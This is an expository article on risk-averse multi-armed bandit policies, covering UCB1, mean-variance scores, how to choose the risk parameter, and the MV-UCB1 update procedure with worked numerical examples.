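# Mean-variance upper confidence bound policies for risk-averse multi-armed bandits

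## Bandits, regret and the upper confidence bound rule

A multi-armed bandit is a problem of repeated choice among options that pay random rewards. The chooser doesn't know in advance how good each option is and can find out only by trying it. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", but a common example is medical. Suppose a clinic has two treatments for the same condition and scores every outcome between 0 and 1. The first treatment averages 0.60, but its results vary widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The second averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. A policy designed to maximise the average score will settle on the first, but many doctors would prefer the second. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013) use this kind of case to motivate their work in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, noting that the treatment that works best on average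 may harm some patients because its effects vary.

A mean-variance policy builds the doctors' preference into the ranking by subtracting a penalty for volatility from each treatment's average. If the penalty is one standard deviation, the first treatment's score drops to 0.30 and the second's only to 0.50, so the second ranks higher. The clinic has to estimate these numbers from the patients it treats, so the policy also adds a bonus to treatments with few trials. That bonus comes from UCB1, an older rule that doesn't account for risk.

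### The protocol

A bandit has K options, called arms. Arm i has a reward distribution with unknown mean μ_i and unknown standard deviation σ_i. The bandit is called stochastic because each arm's distribution stays the same throughout; in other versions, an adversary picks the rewards. In each round the policy chooses one arm, which is called a pull, and receives an independent draw from that arm's distribution. It does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. N_i is the number of pulls of arm i so far, and the horizon T is the total number of rounds. Rewards lie in [0, 1] unless stated otherwise.

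From the N_i rewards that arm i has paid, X_1 to X_{N_i}, the policy can compute two estimates:

- the sample mean, μ̂_i = (1/N_i) Σ X_s
- the sample standard deviation, σ̂_i = √[(1/N_i) Σ (X_s − μ̂_i)²]

If an arm has given rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, its sample mean is 0.60 and its sample standard deviation is about 0.29. After a single pull, the sample standard deviation is always zero, however much the arm's rewards vary.

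### Ordinary regret

The usual yardstick for a bandit policy is regret, the expected shortfall against someone who knew the arm with the highest mean and pulled it in every round. Write μ* for that highest mean and Δ_i = μ* − μ_i for the gap of arm i. Then

R_T = T μ* − E[total reward] = Σ Δ_i E[N_i],

where N_i is now the count at the end of round T. The second form, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives in a few lines, is the useful one. Every pull of an inferior arm costs its gap, so to bound the regret it is enough to bound how often the policy pulls each inferior arm.

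The benchmark here is the best arm's expected total, and this choice matters. Seldin gives the example of K arms that are all fair coins. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so regret as defined above is zero. If the benchmark were instead whichever coin happened to come up best over the T rounds, expected regret would grow roughly like √(½ T ln K), purely because the highest of K random totals is higher on average than a single one.

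In the clinic example, ordinary regret grows by 0.05 with every patient who receives the steady treatment. A risk-averse policy that gives 1,000 patients in a row the steady treatment, as its designer intended, accumulates a regret of 50, which keeps growing as more patients are treated this way. Ordinary regret therefore can't measure the success of a mean-variance policy, which needs a regret defined on both mean and volatility.

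### Exploration against exploitation

A policy that pulls each arm once and then always pulls the one with the highest average reward can easily get stuck on a mediocre arm. If the best arm gives a low reward on its first pull, its average may stay below the mediocre arm's, in which case the policy never pulls it again to correct the mistake. A policy therefore has to trade off exploitation, which is pulling the arm that looks best, against exploration, which is pulling another arm to learn more about it.

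Seldin quantifies the conflict with a simple scheme for two arms, which splits the first rounds evenly between them and then commits to the one with the higher average. A longer trial wastes more pulls on the worse arm, while a shorter one raises the chance of committing to the wrong arm for all the remaining rounds. Minimising a bound on the total regret gives a trial of 4 ln(TΔ²)/Δ² rounds. With a gap Δ of 0.1 and a horizon T of 10,000 rounds, the trial lasts about 1,840 rounds and the bound on regret is about 112, compared with a regret of 1,000 for pulling the worse arm throughout.

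This is a good result, but choosing the trial length requires knowing both T and the gap, and the gap is what the policy is supposed to learn. With more than two arms, the smallest gap determines the trial length for every arm, even those that a few pulls would have ruled out.

### From Hoeffding's inequality to UCB1

UCB1 needs neither number. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted it from an earlier policy of Agrawal's. UCB1 ranks each arm by the highest mean it could plausibly have given the data, an approach usually called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

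How high is plausible? Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives an answer that holds for any distribution on [0, 1]. Take n independent draws with mean μ and sample mean μ̂. For any ε > 0,

P(μ̂ ≤ μ − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and the same bound holds for overshooting, P(μ̂ ≥ μ + ε). With 50 draws, the chance that the sample mean falls 0.2 or more below the true mean is at most e⁻⁴, a bit under 2%. With 200 draws it is about one in nine million.

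Now run the inequality backwards. Choose an acceptable probability of failure δ, set exp(−2nε²) = δ and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Except with probability at most δ, the true mean lies below μ̂ + ε. UCB1 tightens δ as the rounds go by, setting δ = t⁻⁴ in round t. Then ln(1/δ) = 4 ln t, and with n = N_i the margin becomes √(2 ln t / N_i). So the UCB1 index of arm i is

μ̂_i + √(2 log t / N_i),

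with the natural logarithm. The policy pulls every arm once, to avoid dividing by zero, and after that always pulls the arm with the largest index. The second term is the exploration bonus.

Auer and colleagues use the fourth power because Hoeffding's inequality assumes a number of draws fixed beforehand, whereas N_i depends on the rewards. An arm that starts with a run of bad luck gets fewer pulls, so low counts and unluckily low averages tend to go together. They therefore require the bound to hold at every possible count at once and add up the probabilities of failure. A comparison of two arms in round t involves at most t² pairs of counts, each failing with probability at most 2t⁻⁴, so the total for the round is at most 2/t². Summed over all rounds, this is at most π²/3, or about 3.3, so failed bounds add only a few pulls in expectation, however many rounds are played. Seldin treats the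 two arms separately, which leaves only t counts to cover for each, so t⁻³ is enough and the bonus is about 13% smaller, √(3 ln t / (2N_i)).

### A less-tried arm wins

Suppose arm A has received far more of the first 100 pulls than arm B. Here 2 ln 100 ≈ 9.21.

| | Pulls | Average | Exploration bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 80 | 0.60 | √(9.21/80) ≈ 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Arm B | 20 | 0.50 | √(9.21/20) ≈ 0.68 | 1.18 |

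UCB1 pulls B, although B's average is lower by 0.10. (An index can exceed 1, the largest possible mean, without causing a problem because only the order of the indices matters.) B's bonus shrinks with each pull, while A's grows slowly with log t. If B's average stays at 0.50, the policy pulls B for 29 rounds before A's index is larger again. If B were better than its first 20 rewards suggested, those 29 pulls would have revealed it.

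### Logarithmic regret

Auer and colleagues proved that after any number of rounds T, with any reward distributions on [0, 1], the regret of UCB1 is at most

8 Σ (ln T / Δ_i) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_i,

where the first sum runs over the inferior arms. The argument goes roughly like this. For an inferior arm to have the largest index, either one of the confidence bounds has failed, which happens only a few times in expectation, or the arm's bonus is still at least half its gap. Since the bonus falls as the pulls accumulate, the second case ends once the arm has had 8 ln T / Δ_i² pulls. Multiply by the gap, and the first sum appears.

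The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. For two arms with a gap of 0.1, it is about 737 at 10,000 rounds and about 1,106 at a million. The bound rises by half over that hundredfold increase in rounds, whereas the regret from always pulling the wrong arm would rise a hundredfold. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, regret must grow at least logarithmically. Auer and colleagues note, however, that the constant 8/Δ_i² in the number of pulls can be reduced to nearly 1/(2Δ_i²), sixteen times smaller, and they give a more complicated policy, UCB2, that gets arbitrarily close to it.

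The guarantee is weak when arms are hard to tell apart, because the bound divides by the gap between them. In the clinic example, where the gap is 0.05, the bound allows a regret of about 1,474 after 10,000 patients, but giving every patient the worse treatment would produce a regret of only 500. The bound is uninformative until about 33,000 patients have been treated. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Bandits*, raise the same problem for financial markets. They point out that telling two arms apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls of each, and that the regret of UCB1 grows almost linearly over a shorter horizon.

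### Trading mean against variance

UCB1 does not use the sample standard deviation. Two arms with the same average and the same number of pulls have the same index, even if one gives a reward of 0.5 every time and the other alternates between 0 and 1. Auer and colleagues' variant, UCB1-Tuned, estimates each arm's variance but uses it to set the size of the bonus. A volatile arm therefore gets a larger bonus and, if anything, more pulls, which is the opposite of what a risk-averse user wants.

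The idea of penalising volatility comes from finance. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return, because it puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return and never favours a diversified portfolio. He proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable. He called a portfolio efficient if it has the least variance for a given expected return or more, and the highest expected return for a given variance or less. Among efficient portfolios, higher expected return comes with higher variance, and Markowitz left the choice to the investor. He received the Nobel prize for this work in 1990. According to Palomar, in *Portfolio Optimization*, the idea is still central to the field, though most practitioners modify the plain version with heuristics or avoid it altogether.

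The bandit version of Markowitz's trade-off between mean and variance uses it to rank single arms, but loses the diversification that he wanted it for. An investor who splits money equally between two independent assets with the same variance halves the variance of each period's return. A bandit policy pulls one arm per round, so alternating between two such arms leaves the variance of each reward unchanged. If the arms have different means, alternating also adds variance to the sequence of rewards.

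Researchers studied risk-averse learning in the full-information setting before they studied it with bandits. The full-information setting is easier because the learner sees what every option paid in each round. *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning* (Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman, 2006) showed that if the reward sequences can be arbitrary, no online algorithm is guaranteed to catch up with the option that has the best mean minus standard deviation, even with only two options. *Online Variance Minimization* (Warmuth and Kuzmin, 2006) left out returns and bounded how much more total variance an online algorithm incurs than the best fixed portfolio in hindsight.

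Sani and colleagues applied the mean-variance criterion to stochastic bandits in work first presented in 2012, which they describe as the first to introduce risk aversion to that setting. Earlier papers had studied how widely a bandit policy's regret can vary, but still used the arm with the highest mean as the benchmark. Sani and colleagues score an arm by σ² − ρ̃μ, where smaller is better and the risk tolerance ρ̃ ≥ 0 sets how much variance a unit of mean is worth. At ρ̃ = 0 only variance counts, and as ρ̃ grows the problem approaches the ordinary bandit problem. Their policy, MV-LCB, closely follows UCB1. It estimates each arm's score from its rewards, bounds the estimation error with a Hoeffding-type inequality, and ranks the arm by the most favourable value within that bound. Cuonzo and Deliu use a later, related policy, MV-UCB1, which keeps the UCB1 bonus but replaces the sample mean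 with a weighted difference of sample mean and sample standard deviation.

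## Choosing the score and the mixing parameter

An arm's score is its risk-adjusted value before the policy adds the exploration bonus. The choice of score determines which arm counts as best, and therefore which arm the policy should settle on once it has learned enough. Choosing a score requires choosing both a formula and a value for its mixing parameter. The same parameter value can rank an arm first under one formula and last under another.

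### Three published scores

Sani and colleagues minimise σ² − ρ̃μ. Hu, Charpentier and colleagues (2022), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting*, minimise (1 − ρ)σ² − ρμ instead, with a weight ρ between 0 and 1. Their work began as a preprint, and the journal version came out in 2025. Cuonzo and Deliu maximise ρμ − (1 − ρ)σ, which is the score in MV-UCB1. With the signs arranged so that larger is better, the three look like this:

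| Score | Used by | Mean alone counts at | Volatility alone counts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ̃μ − σ² | Sani and colleagues | the limit ρ̃ → ∞ | ρ̃ = 0 |
| ρμ − (1 − ρ)σ² | Hu and colleagues | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0 |
| ρμ − (1 − ρ)σ | Cuonzo and Deliu | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0 |

The two scores with a variance penalty rank the arms identically when ρ̃ = ρ/(1 − ρ), a conversion that Hu and colleagues give for every ρ below 1. Under this conversion, their score equals (1 − ρ) times the older one, and multiplying every arm's score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. For example, ρ = 0.5 corresponds to ρ̃ = 1, and ρ = 0.9 to ρ̃ = 9. The inverse is ρ = ρ̃/(1 + ρ̃).

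Changing ρ cannot turn a variance penalty into a standard-deviation penalty. It multiplies every arm's penalty by the same factor, whereas replacing σ with σ² multiplies each arm's penalty by that arm's own σ. If one arm has twice the standard deviation of another, its penalty is twice as large under the standard-deviation score and four times as large under the variance score.

Cuonzo and Deliu nevertheless call their score "mean-variance". The name has some precedent in finance, where Johnstone and Lindley (2013) point out in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* that mean-variance analysis has long been done with the standard deviation on the axis. This doesn't change which portfolios are efficient in Markowitz's sense, because a portfolio with less variance also has a smaller standard deviation. The choice does matter when a policy subtracts a fixed multiple of the variance or the standard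 deviation from the mean.

A value of ρ copied from a paper also has to be read with the formula it came from. All three papers write their parameter as a plain ρ, and Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, write the score of Sani and colleagues as γμ − σ². In all of these, a larger parameter means more willingness to take risk. Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak (2025), in *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling*, also call their ρ a risk tolerance, but they multiply the variance by it in the denominator of a ratio, so a larger ρ means less willingness to take risk.

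### The two extremes

At ρ = 1 the score is just the mean, so MV-UCB1 becomes UCB1. At ρ = 0 the score depends only on variance, so the best arm is the one with the lowest variance, whatever its mean. An arm that always returns 0 then ties with an arm that always returns 1, and both beat any arm whose rewards vary. Sani and colleagues describe a policy that picks one of two such constant arms at random and pulls it forever. When only variance counts, this policy has no regret, even if it picks the arm that always returns 0.

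Shah and colleagues treat this loss of one component as a structural weakness of additive scores, and note that some researchers handle it by switching between algorithms according to the value of ρ. It seems a weakness only if someone wants to use extreme values of ρ. A designer who cares about both mean and volatility will choose a value in between, and finding the right one is harder than handling the extremes.

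### Three arms, two different answers

Take three arms:

- arm A has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10
- arm B has mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.27
- arm C has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.40

More reward comes with more volatility, so none of the three is obviously wrong. Their true scores for a few values of ρ are:

| ρ | Standard-deviation penalty: A, B, C | Best | Variance penalty: A, B, C | Best |
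|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.020, −0.086, −0.160 | A | 0.092, 0.072, 0.032 | A |
| 0.35 | 0.110, 0.052, 0.020 | A | 0.169, 0.180, 0.176 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.200, 0.190, 0.200 | A and C | 0.245, 0.289, 0.320 | C |
| 0.60 | 0.260, 0.282, 0.320 | C | 0.296, 0.361, 0.416 | C |

At ρ = 0.35, A comes first with the standard-deviation penalty and last with the variance penalty.

The ranking of two arms changes only where their scores are equal. If arm j has both the higher mean and the higher volatility, it overtakes arm i at

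ρ = (σ_j − σ_i) / [(σ_j − σ_i) + (μ_j − μ_i)].

With the standard-deviation penalty, C overtakes A at exactly ρ = 0.5. B beats A only when ρ is above 0.531 and beats C only when ρ is below 0.464, so B is never best. The variance penalty replaces each σ with σ². B then overtakes A at a ρ of about 0.295 and C overtakes B at about 0.367, so B is best between those values. Because only the variance penalty can make B best, no conversion between the two penalties exists.

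The reason is that the two penalties differ in how much extra mean they require for an increase in standard deviation. Moving from A to B adds 0.15 to the mean and 0.17 to the standard deviation, a gain of 0.88 in mean per unit of standard deviation. Moving from B to C adds another 0.15 to the mean and 0.13 to the standard deviation, a gain of 1.15 per unit. A standard-deviation penalty requires the same gain per unit at every level of risk, so anyone willing to move from A to B should also be willing to move to C. Under a variance penalty, the required gain rises with the standard deviation. At ρ̃ = 0.5, for instance, the gain in mean must be 0.4 times the size of a small increase in standard deviation that starts from 0.10, and 1.6 times the size of one that starts from 0.40. A user can therefore accept the move to B and refuse the move to C.

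B is a reasonable choice, since someone who wants the highest mean with a standard deviation below 0.30 would choose it. MV-UCB1's score can't express that preference at any ρ.

### The mixing parameter works through switching points

Between two switching points, changing ρ changes the gaps between the scores but not the best arm. With the standard-deviation penalty, A is the best arm at both ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.45, while the best arm at 0.49 differs from the one at 0.51. The best arm depends on which side of each switching point ρ falls, so it is misleading to read ρ as a percentage of concern for reward.

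A benchmark from Hu and colleagues shows the same thing on a larger scale. They took fifteen Gaussian arms from Sani and colleagues, with means from 0.10 to 0.79 and variances from 0.05 to 0.85, and ran their policy at fifteen values of ρ̃ from 0 to 10,000. The lowest-variance arm is best at ρ̃ = 0.001, an arm with mean 0.55 and variance 0.24 is best at ρ̃ = 1, and the highest-mean arm is best at ρ̃ = 1,000. The listed means and variances imply that the best arm changes at only five values of ρ̃, roughly 0.24, 0.36, 0.71, 1.56 and 4.5, and that nine of the fifteen arms are never best. Twelve of the fifteen tested values lie outside the range from 0.24 to 4.5, so those twelve cover only two target arms, the one with the lowest variance and the one with the highest mean.

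The two penalties don't always disagree, incidentally. On these fifteen arms the same six can be best under either, although the switching points differ.

### Units and time periods

Suppose the designer multiplies all rewards by a positive constant k, for example by writing them as percentages. This multiplies every mean and standard deviation by k, so a score with a standard-deviation penalty is also multiplied by k and the ranking of the arms stays the same. But variances are multiplied by k², so a variance penalty gains an extra factor of k relative to the mean, and the ranking can change.

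With the variance penalty at ρ = 0.35, B is best when rewards run from 0 to 1. If the same rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the scores are −47.5 for A, −451 for B and −1,012 for C, so A is best. If they are rescaled to run from 0 to 0.1, C is best. To keep the original ranking, the designer has to multiply ρ̃ by the same factor k as the rewards. Going from the unit scale to the percentage scale, ρ̃ rises from 0.54 to 54, so ρ rises from 0.35 to 0.98. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking under any of the three scores.

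Market returns make this more than a curiosity. Cuonzo and Deliu test their policies on three portfolio strategies, using daily returns from January 2018 to February 2025:

- cash, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0
- an equal split across ten funds, with mean 0.0003 and standard deviation 0.0083
- a Markowitz portfolio of the same funds, with mean 0.0001 and standard deviation 0.0056

With MV-UCB1's score, the equal split overtakes cash only at a ρ of about 0.965. A designer who picks ρ = 0.5 as a neutral middle value, or even 0.9, has in effect set the policy to hold cash for seven years. The Markowitz portfolio, like arm B, is never best. With a variance penalty on the same figures, the switching point is about 0.19, or about 0.96 if the returns are expressed as percentages. Cuonzo and Deliu don't report the value of ρ behind their MV-UCB1 results, so it is hard to say which arm the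 policy should have found.

A drawback of the standard-deviation penalty is that it depends on the length of a round. Sani and colleagues note that the variance of a sum of n independent rewards is n times the variance of one. Going from daily to yearly returns multiplies both the mean and the variance by about 252, the number of trading days, so a ranking by mean and variance doesn't change. The standard deviation grows only by √252, or about 16. If days are independent, the point where the equal split overtakes cash falls from 0.965 to about 0.64. Users therefore have to state the reward unit with a variance penalty and the period with a standard-deviation penalty.

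Shah and colleagues avoid the unit problem by dividing by risk instead of subtracting it. The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure in finance, divides the mean by the standard deviation, so multiplying all rewards by k leaves it unchanged. Their own version is μ/(L₀ + ρσ²), where L₀ is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. Its ranking is independent of units only if L₀ is multiplied by k². The Sharpe ratio has no ρ, but the designer must still choose a baseline to subtract from the rewards, and this choice can change which arm ranks first. Arms A, B and C have Sharpe ratios of 5.0, 2.4 and 2.0, so A ranks first. Subtracting a baseline of 0.45 from every reward changes the ratios to 0.50, 0.74 and 0.88, so C ranks first.

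### Choosing ρ from an exchange rate

The most natural way to set ρ is to ask the user for a price. Let q be the extra mean reward that would just make up for one extra unit of standard deviation. Two arms that differ by exactly this trade should tie, which gives

ρ = 1/(1 + q)

for MV-UCB1's score. If the user wants one unit of mean for each unit of standard deviation, then q = 1 and ρ = 0.5. If the user wants two, ρ is 1/3. A penalty of one full standard deviation, as in the clinic example, corresponds to q = 1.

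People rarely know their q, but they can compare two concrete options, and each comparison puts a limit on it. Doctors who prefer the clinic's steady treatment to its volatile one accept a mean that is 0.05 lower for a standard deviation that is 0.25 lower, so their q is more than 0.2 and their ρ is below 0.83. An analyst can narrow the range by asking how much lower the steady treatment's mean could go before they changed their minds.

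A variance penalty trades mean reward for standard deviation at the rate 2σ/ρ̃, which depends on σ. The designer can therefore pick a typical standard deviation σ₀ and set ρ̃ = 2σ₀/q. For q = 1 and σ₀ = 0.25, this gives ρ̃ = 0.5, or ρ = 1/3, and B is the best of the three arms. With a standard-deviation penalty and the same q, A and C tie.

A useful next check is to compute the switching points for a few plausible arms, using past data or guesses, and see whether the chosen ρ picks the arm the user would pick. If ρ is very close to a switching point, the policy will have trouble telling the leading arms apart, and small changes in the arms could change which one ranks first.

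### A sure zero can beat a free lottery

A more basic objection to all of these scores is that they can rank an arm above one that never pays less and sometimes pays more. For example, nobody who likes reward would choose an arm that always pays 0 over a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. The coin has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its score with the standard-deviation penalty is ρ − 0.5. The arm that always pays 0 has a score of 0, so it ranks higher whenever ρ is below 1/2. With the variance penalty, the coin's score is 0.75ρ − 0.25, and the zero arm ranks higher whenever ρ is below 1/3.

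Arm C is not safe either. If rewards lie in [0, 1], an arm can have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40 only if it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If the arms are treatments and a reward of 1 means a cure, C cures 80% of patients, but a standard-deviation penalty with ρ below 1/3 ranks it behind a treatment that never cures anyone.

One option has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its chance of paying more than any given amount is at least as high, and for some amount is higher. The objection that mean-variance rankings violate dominance goes back to Karl Borch in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate it with two lottery tickets. One pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and the other pays 45 or −5 with equal probability. Their means are 10 and 20 and their variances are 225 and 625, so someone could judge that the extra variance cancels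 out the extra mean, even though the second ticket dominates the first. Borch concluded that indifference curves between mean and variance cannot exist. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far, and read the example as showing only that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between *every* pair of options with those means and variances.

The narrower conclusion is still a problem for a policy designer, because the policy ranks every pair by those two numbers. With a standard-deviation penalty, no choice of ρ below 1 prevents the mistake. For example, a free ticket that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), which is far larger than the mean when p is small. At ρ = 0.9, the ticket scores below a sure zero whenever p is less than about 1.2%.

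If rewards lie in [0, 1], a ρ̃ of at least 2, which is a ρ of at least 2/3, ensures that the variance penalty never ranks a dominated arm above the arm that dominates it. This is because improving some of an arm's rewards without worsening any can raise its variance, but by less than twice the rise in its mean. In the three-arm example, however, the policy selects C for every ρ above 0.367, so at 2/3 it picks the same arm as a policy that ignores risk.

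### Replies to the objection, and their limits

One reply is to remove dominated options first and apply the mean-variance score to the rest, which Johnstone and Lindley trace to work by Hanoch, Levy and Sarnat around 1970. This works well for an investor who knows the distributions, but a bandit policy has to learn them, and the sample mean and standard deviation aren't enough to find the dominated arms. Johnstone and Lindley cite a general proof that no set of conditions on a fixed number of moments (mean, variance, skewness and so on) can establish dominance. The policy would have to store every reward and compare whole distributions. A designer can easily leave out any arm known in advance to be pointless, such as one that always pays zero in a problem where no other arm can lose money. Cash in the portfolio example doesn't qualify, since the funds can lose money.

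Another reply is that the trouble disappears when rewards are Gaussian. Two Gaussian arms with different standard deviations never dominate each other, because the more volatile one always has some chance of a worse result. There is also a positive argument for the variance penalty. In expected utility theory, a rational chooser assigns a utility to each payoff and maximises its average. Johnstone and Lindley work through the utility 1 − exp(−κx), where a larger κ > 0 means more risk aversion. For Gaussian payoffs its average is

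1 − exp(−κμ + κ²σ²/2),

so the chooser ranks options by μ − κσ²/2. This is exactly a variance penalty with ρ̃ = 2/κ.

MV-UCB1's standard-deviation penalty lacks this support. Johnstone and Lindley report a condition, due to Chipman, that a function V(σ, μ) must meet to be the expected utility of Gaussian payoffs: (1/σ) ∂V/∂σ = ∂²V/∂μ². No increasing function of μ − qσ meets it. For Gaussian arms, though, the standard-deviation score has a simpler meaning, because μ − qσ is a fixed percentile of the reward. At ρ = 0.5 the score ranks arms by roughly their 16th percentile, and at ρ = 0.38 by roughly their 5th. A user who thinks about risk in terms of bad outcomes may find a percentile easier to choose than a penalty weight.

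Rewards are not always close to Gaussian. Arm C's rewards can't be, because they are always 0 or 1. The market data aren't either. The worst daily return of Cuonzo and Deliu's equal split was −0.0852, more than ten standard deviations below its mean, which would essentially never happen under a Gaussian distribution. Sani and colleagues themselves consider their score justified, from the standpoint of expected utility, only for Gaussian arms. They add that variance penalizes deviations above and below the mean equally. An arm that usually gives 0.5 and occasionally 1 incurs the same penalty as one that usually gives 0.5 and, equally often, 0, although most users would call only the second one risky. Tail-risk measures address this by depending only on the bad outcomes.

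The objection also does not apply when steadiness is itself the goal. For example, when a drug is meant to keep a patient's blood pressure near a target, a reading above the target is as bad as one equally far below it. If the loss is the squared distance from a target a, its expected value is σ² + (μ − a)², which includes the variance because the user cares about it. If more reward is always better, Johnstone and Lindley require that no possible payoff exceed a. It isn't enough for the means to stay below a. With rewards in [0, 1] and a target of 1, the condition holds, and the expected losses are 0.260 for A, 0.195 for B and 0.200 for C. B has the lowest loss, and no dominated arm can win because every increase in reward reduces the loss. However, this loss is not one of the three published scores, because it contains the square of the mean.

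A limit on volatility, such as an investment mandate might impose, accepts any volatility up to a ceiling, whereas a mean-variance score penalizes all of it. With a ceiling of 0.30 on the standard deviation, the user wants B. The variance penalty selects B only if ρ is between 0.295 and 0.367, and MV-UCB1's score never selects it.

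## Setting the exploration bonus and running the policy

Once the designer has chosen a score, the remaining decision is how much exploration to add to it. MV-UCB1 uses the bonus of UCB1 with two adjustable constants. After t pulls in total, Cuonzo and Deliu give arm i the index

ρμ̂_i − (1 − ρ)σ̂_i + c√(β log t / (2N_i)).

The constant c is the width of the reward range, b − a for rewards between a and b. The constant β sets the acceptable failure probability in Hoeffding's inequality to t^(−β). For rewards in [0, 1], c = 1, and β = 4 gives the bonus √(2 log t / N_i), as in UCB1. Only the product c√β affects the index, so doubling c has the same effect as multiplying β by four. The simplest approach is to leave β at 4 and use c to match the scale of the rewards.

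### The policy step by step

1. Choose ρ, c and β. For every arm, set the count N_i, the mean m_i and the sum of squared deviations S_i to zero.
2. Pull every arm twice, updating its three numbers after each pull as in step 5.
3. For every arm, compute σ̂_i = √(S_i / N_i) and then the index.
4. Pull the arm with the largest index, breaking ties at random.
5. Call the new reward x. Add 1 to N_i and let d = x − m_i. Add d/N_i to m_i. Then add d(x − m_i) to S_i, using the new m_i.
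6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until round T.

Step 5 gives the same mean and standard deviation as recomputing them from all the arm's rewards, but it needs only three stored numbers per arm and a fixed amount of work per round. A common alternative is to store the sum of squared rewards and subtract the squared mean at the end. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) uses this method for UCB1-Tuned, and it works well for rewards in [0, 1]. But if the rewards are large numbers that differ only slightly, the subtraction can lose all its accuracy to rounding and even produce a negative variance, so that taking the square root causes an error.

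MV-UCB1 needs at least two initial pulls per arm, one more than UCB1, because an arm with a single reward would receive no volatility penalty.

### Five rounds by hand

Take arms A and C from the earlier example, with ρ = 0.6, c = 1 and β = 4. C has the higher true score, 0.32 against 0.26. Suppose A's first two rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, and C's are both 1.

| Pulls so far | A: pulls, score + bonus = index | C: pulls, score + bonus = index | Next pull | Reward |
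|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 pulls, 0.260 + 1.177 = 1.437 | 2 pulls, 0.600 + 1.177 = 1.777 | C | 0 |
| 5 | 2 pulls, 0.260 + 1.269 = 1.529 | 3 pulls, 0.211 + 1.036 = 1.247 | A | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3 pulls, 0.267 + 1.093 = 1.360 | 3 pulls, 0.211 + 1.093 = 1.304 | A | 0.6 |
| 7 | 4 pulls, 0.282 + 0.986 = 1.268 | 3 pulls, 0.211 + 1.139 = 1.350 | C | 1 |
| 8 | 4 pulls, 0.282 + 1.020 = 1.302 | 4 pulls, 0.277 + 1.020 = 1.296 | A | |

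Because C's two rewards are identical, its standard deviation is zero and its score is 0.600, almost double its true score. Its next reward is 0. In step 5, d is −1, the mean falls from 1 to 0.667 and S rises from 0 to 0.667, so the standard deviation is √(0.667/3) ≈ 0.471. C's score drops to 0.6 × 0.667 − 0.4 × 0.471 ≈ 0.211.

A leads in the next two rounds because of both its score and its lower count. After seven pulls, A has the better score but C has the larger bonus, and the policy pulls C. After eight pulls, A and C are nearly tied. The bonuses are still about seventeen times the true score gap of 0.06, so at this stage the policy mostly balances the counts.

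### Two opposite uses of the standard deviation

Two other members of the UCB family also compute each arm's sample standard deviation, but they use it to find the arm with the highest mean. One is UCB1-Tuned, for which Auer and colleagues use the bonus

√( (log t / N_i) · min{1/4, σ̂_i² + √(2 log t / N_i)} ).

The expression inside the braces is an upper bound on the arm's variance, capped at 1/4 because no reward in [0, 1] can have a larger variance. The other is UCB-V, which Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, introduced with a regret guarantee that UCB1-Tuned lacks. For rewards in [0, b], its index is

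μ̂_i + √(2σ̂_i² ζ log t / N_i) + 3bζ log t / N_i,

where ζ controls the amount of exploration and a typical value is 1.2.

Noise therefore raises an arm's index in both policies, because the mean is harder to estimate, and lowers it in MV-UCB1. Suppose two arms have the same sample mean of 0.50 and 500 pulls each, so that t = 1,000, and differ only in their sample standard deviations:

| Arm | Sample standard deviation | UCB1 index | UCB-V index | UCB1-Tuned index | MV-UCB1 index at ρ = 0.5 |
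|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.05 | 0.666 | 0.559 | 0.548 | 0.391 |
| Noisy | 0.40 | 0.666 | 0.623 | 0.559 | 0.216 |

UCB-V and UCB1-Tuned pull the noisy arm, while MV-UCB1 pulls the steady one. UCB-V would pull the noisy arm even if its mean were 0.06 lower. This preference fades with more pulls because the bonus goes to zero, but MV-UCB1's penalty does not shrink over time.

For a user who only wants a high mean, variance-aware bonuses can avoid many pulls of suboptimal arms. Audibert and colleagues bound the regret of UCB-V by 10 Σ (σ_i²/Δ_i + 2b) log T, while the corresponding bound for UCB1 has b² in place of σ_i². The advantage depends on the arms having low variance. Izri, Groz and Maniu (2026), in *UCB-min*, ran both policies on twenty simulated arms for 20,000 rounds. With low noise, the final regret was about 1,006 for UCB1, 777 for UCB-V and 95 for a refined version of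 UCB-V. With high noise, it was 1,064 for UCB1 and 3,248 for UCB-V. Their own policy computes both kinds of bonus for each arm and uses the smaller one.

A designer could add UCB-V's bonus to a mean-variance score, but the bonus would raise an arm's index as σ̂ grows, while the risk penalty would lower it. At ρ = 0.5 and t = 1,000, the main part of the bonus is about σ̂√(16.6/N), which exceeds the penalty of 0.5σ̂ until the arm has been pulled about 66 times. Until then, more noise raises an arm's index, even though the policy is meant to avoid noise. UCB-V's bonus also covers only the error in the sample mean, whereas a mean-variance score also has error from the variance estimate.

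### Is the UCB1 bonus wide enough?

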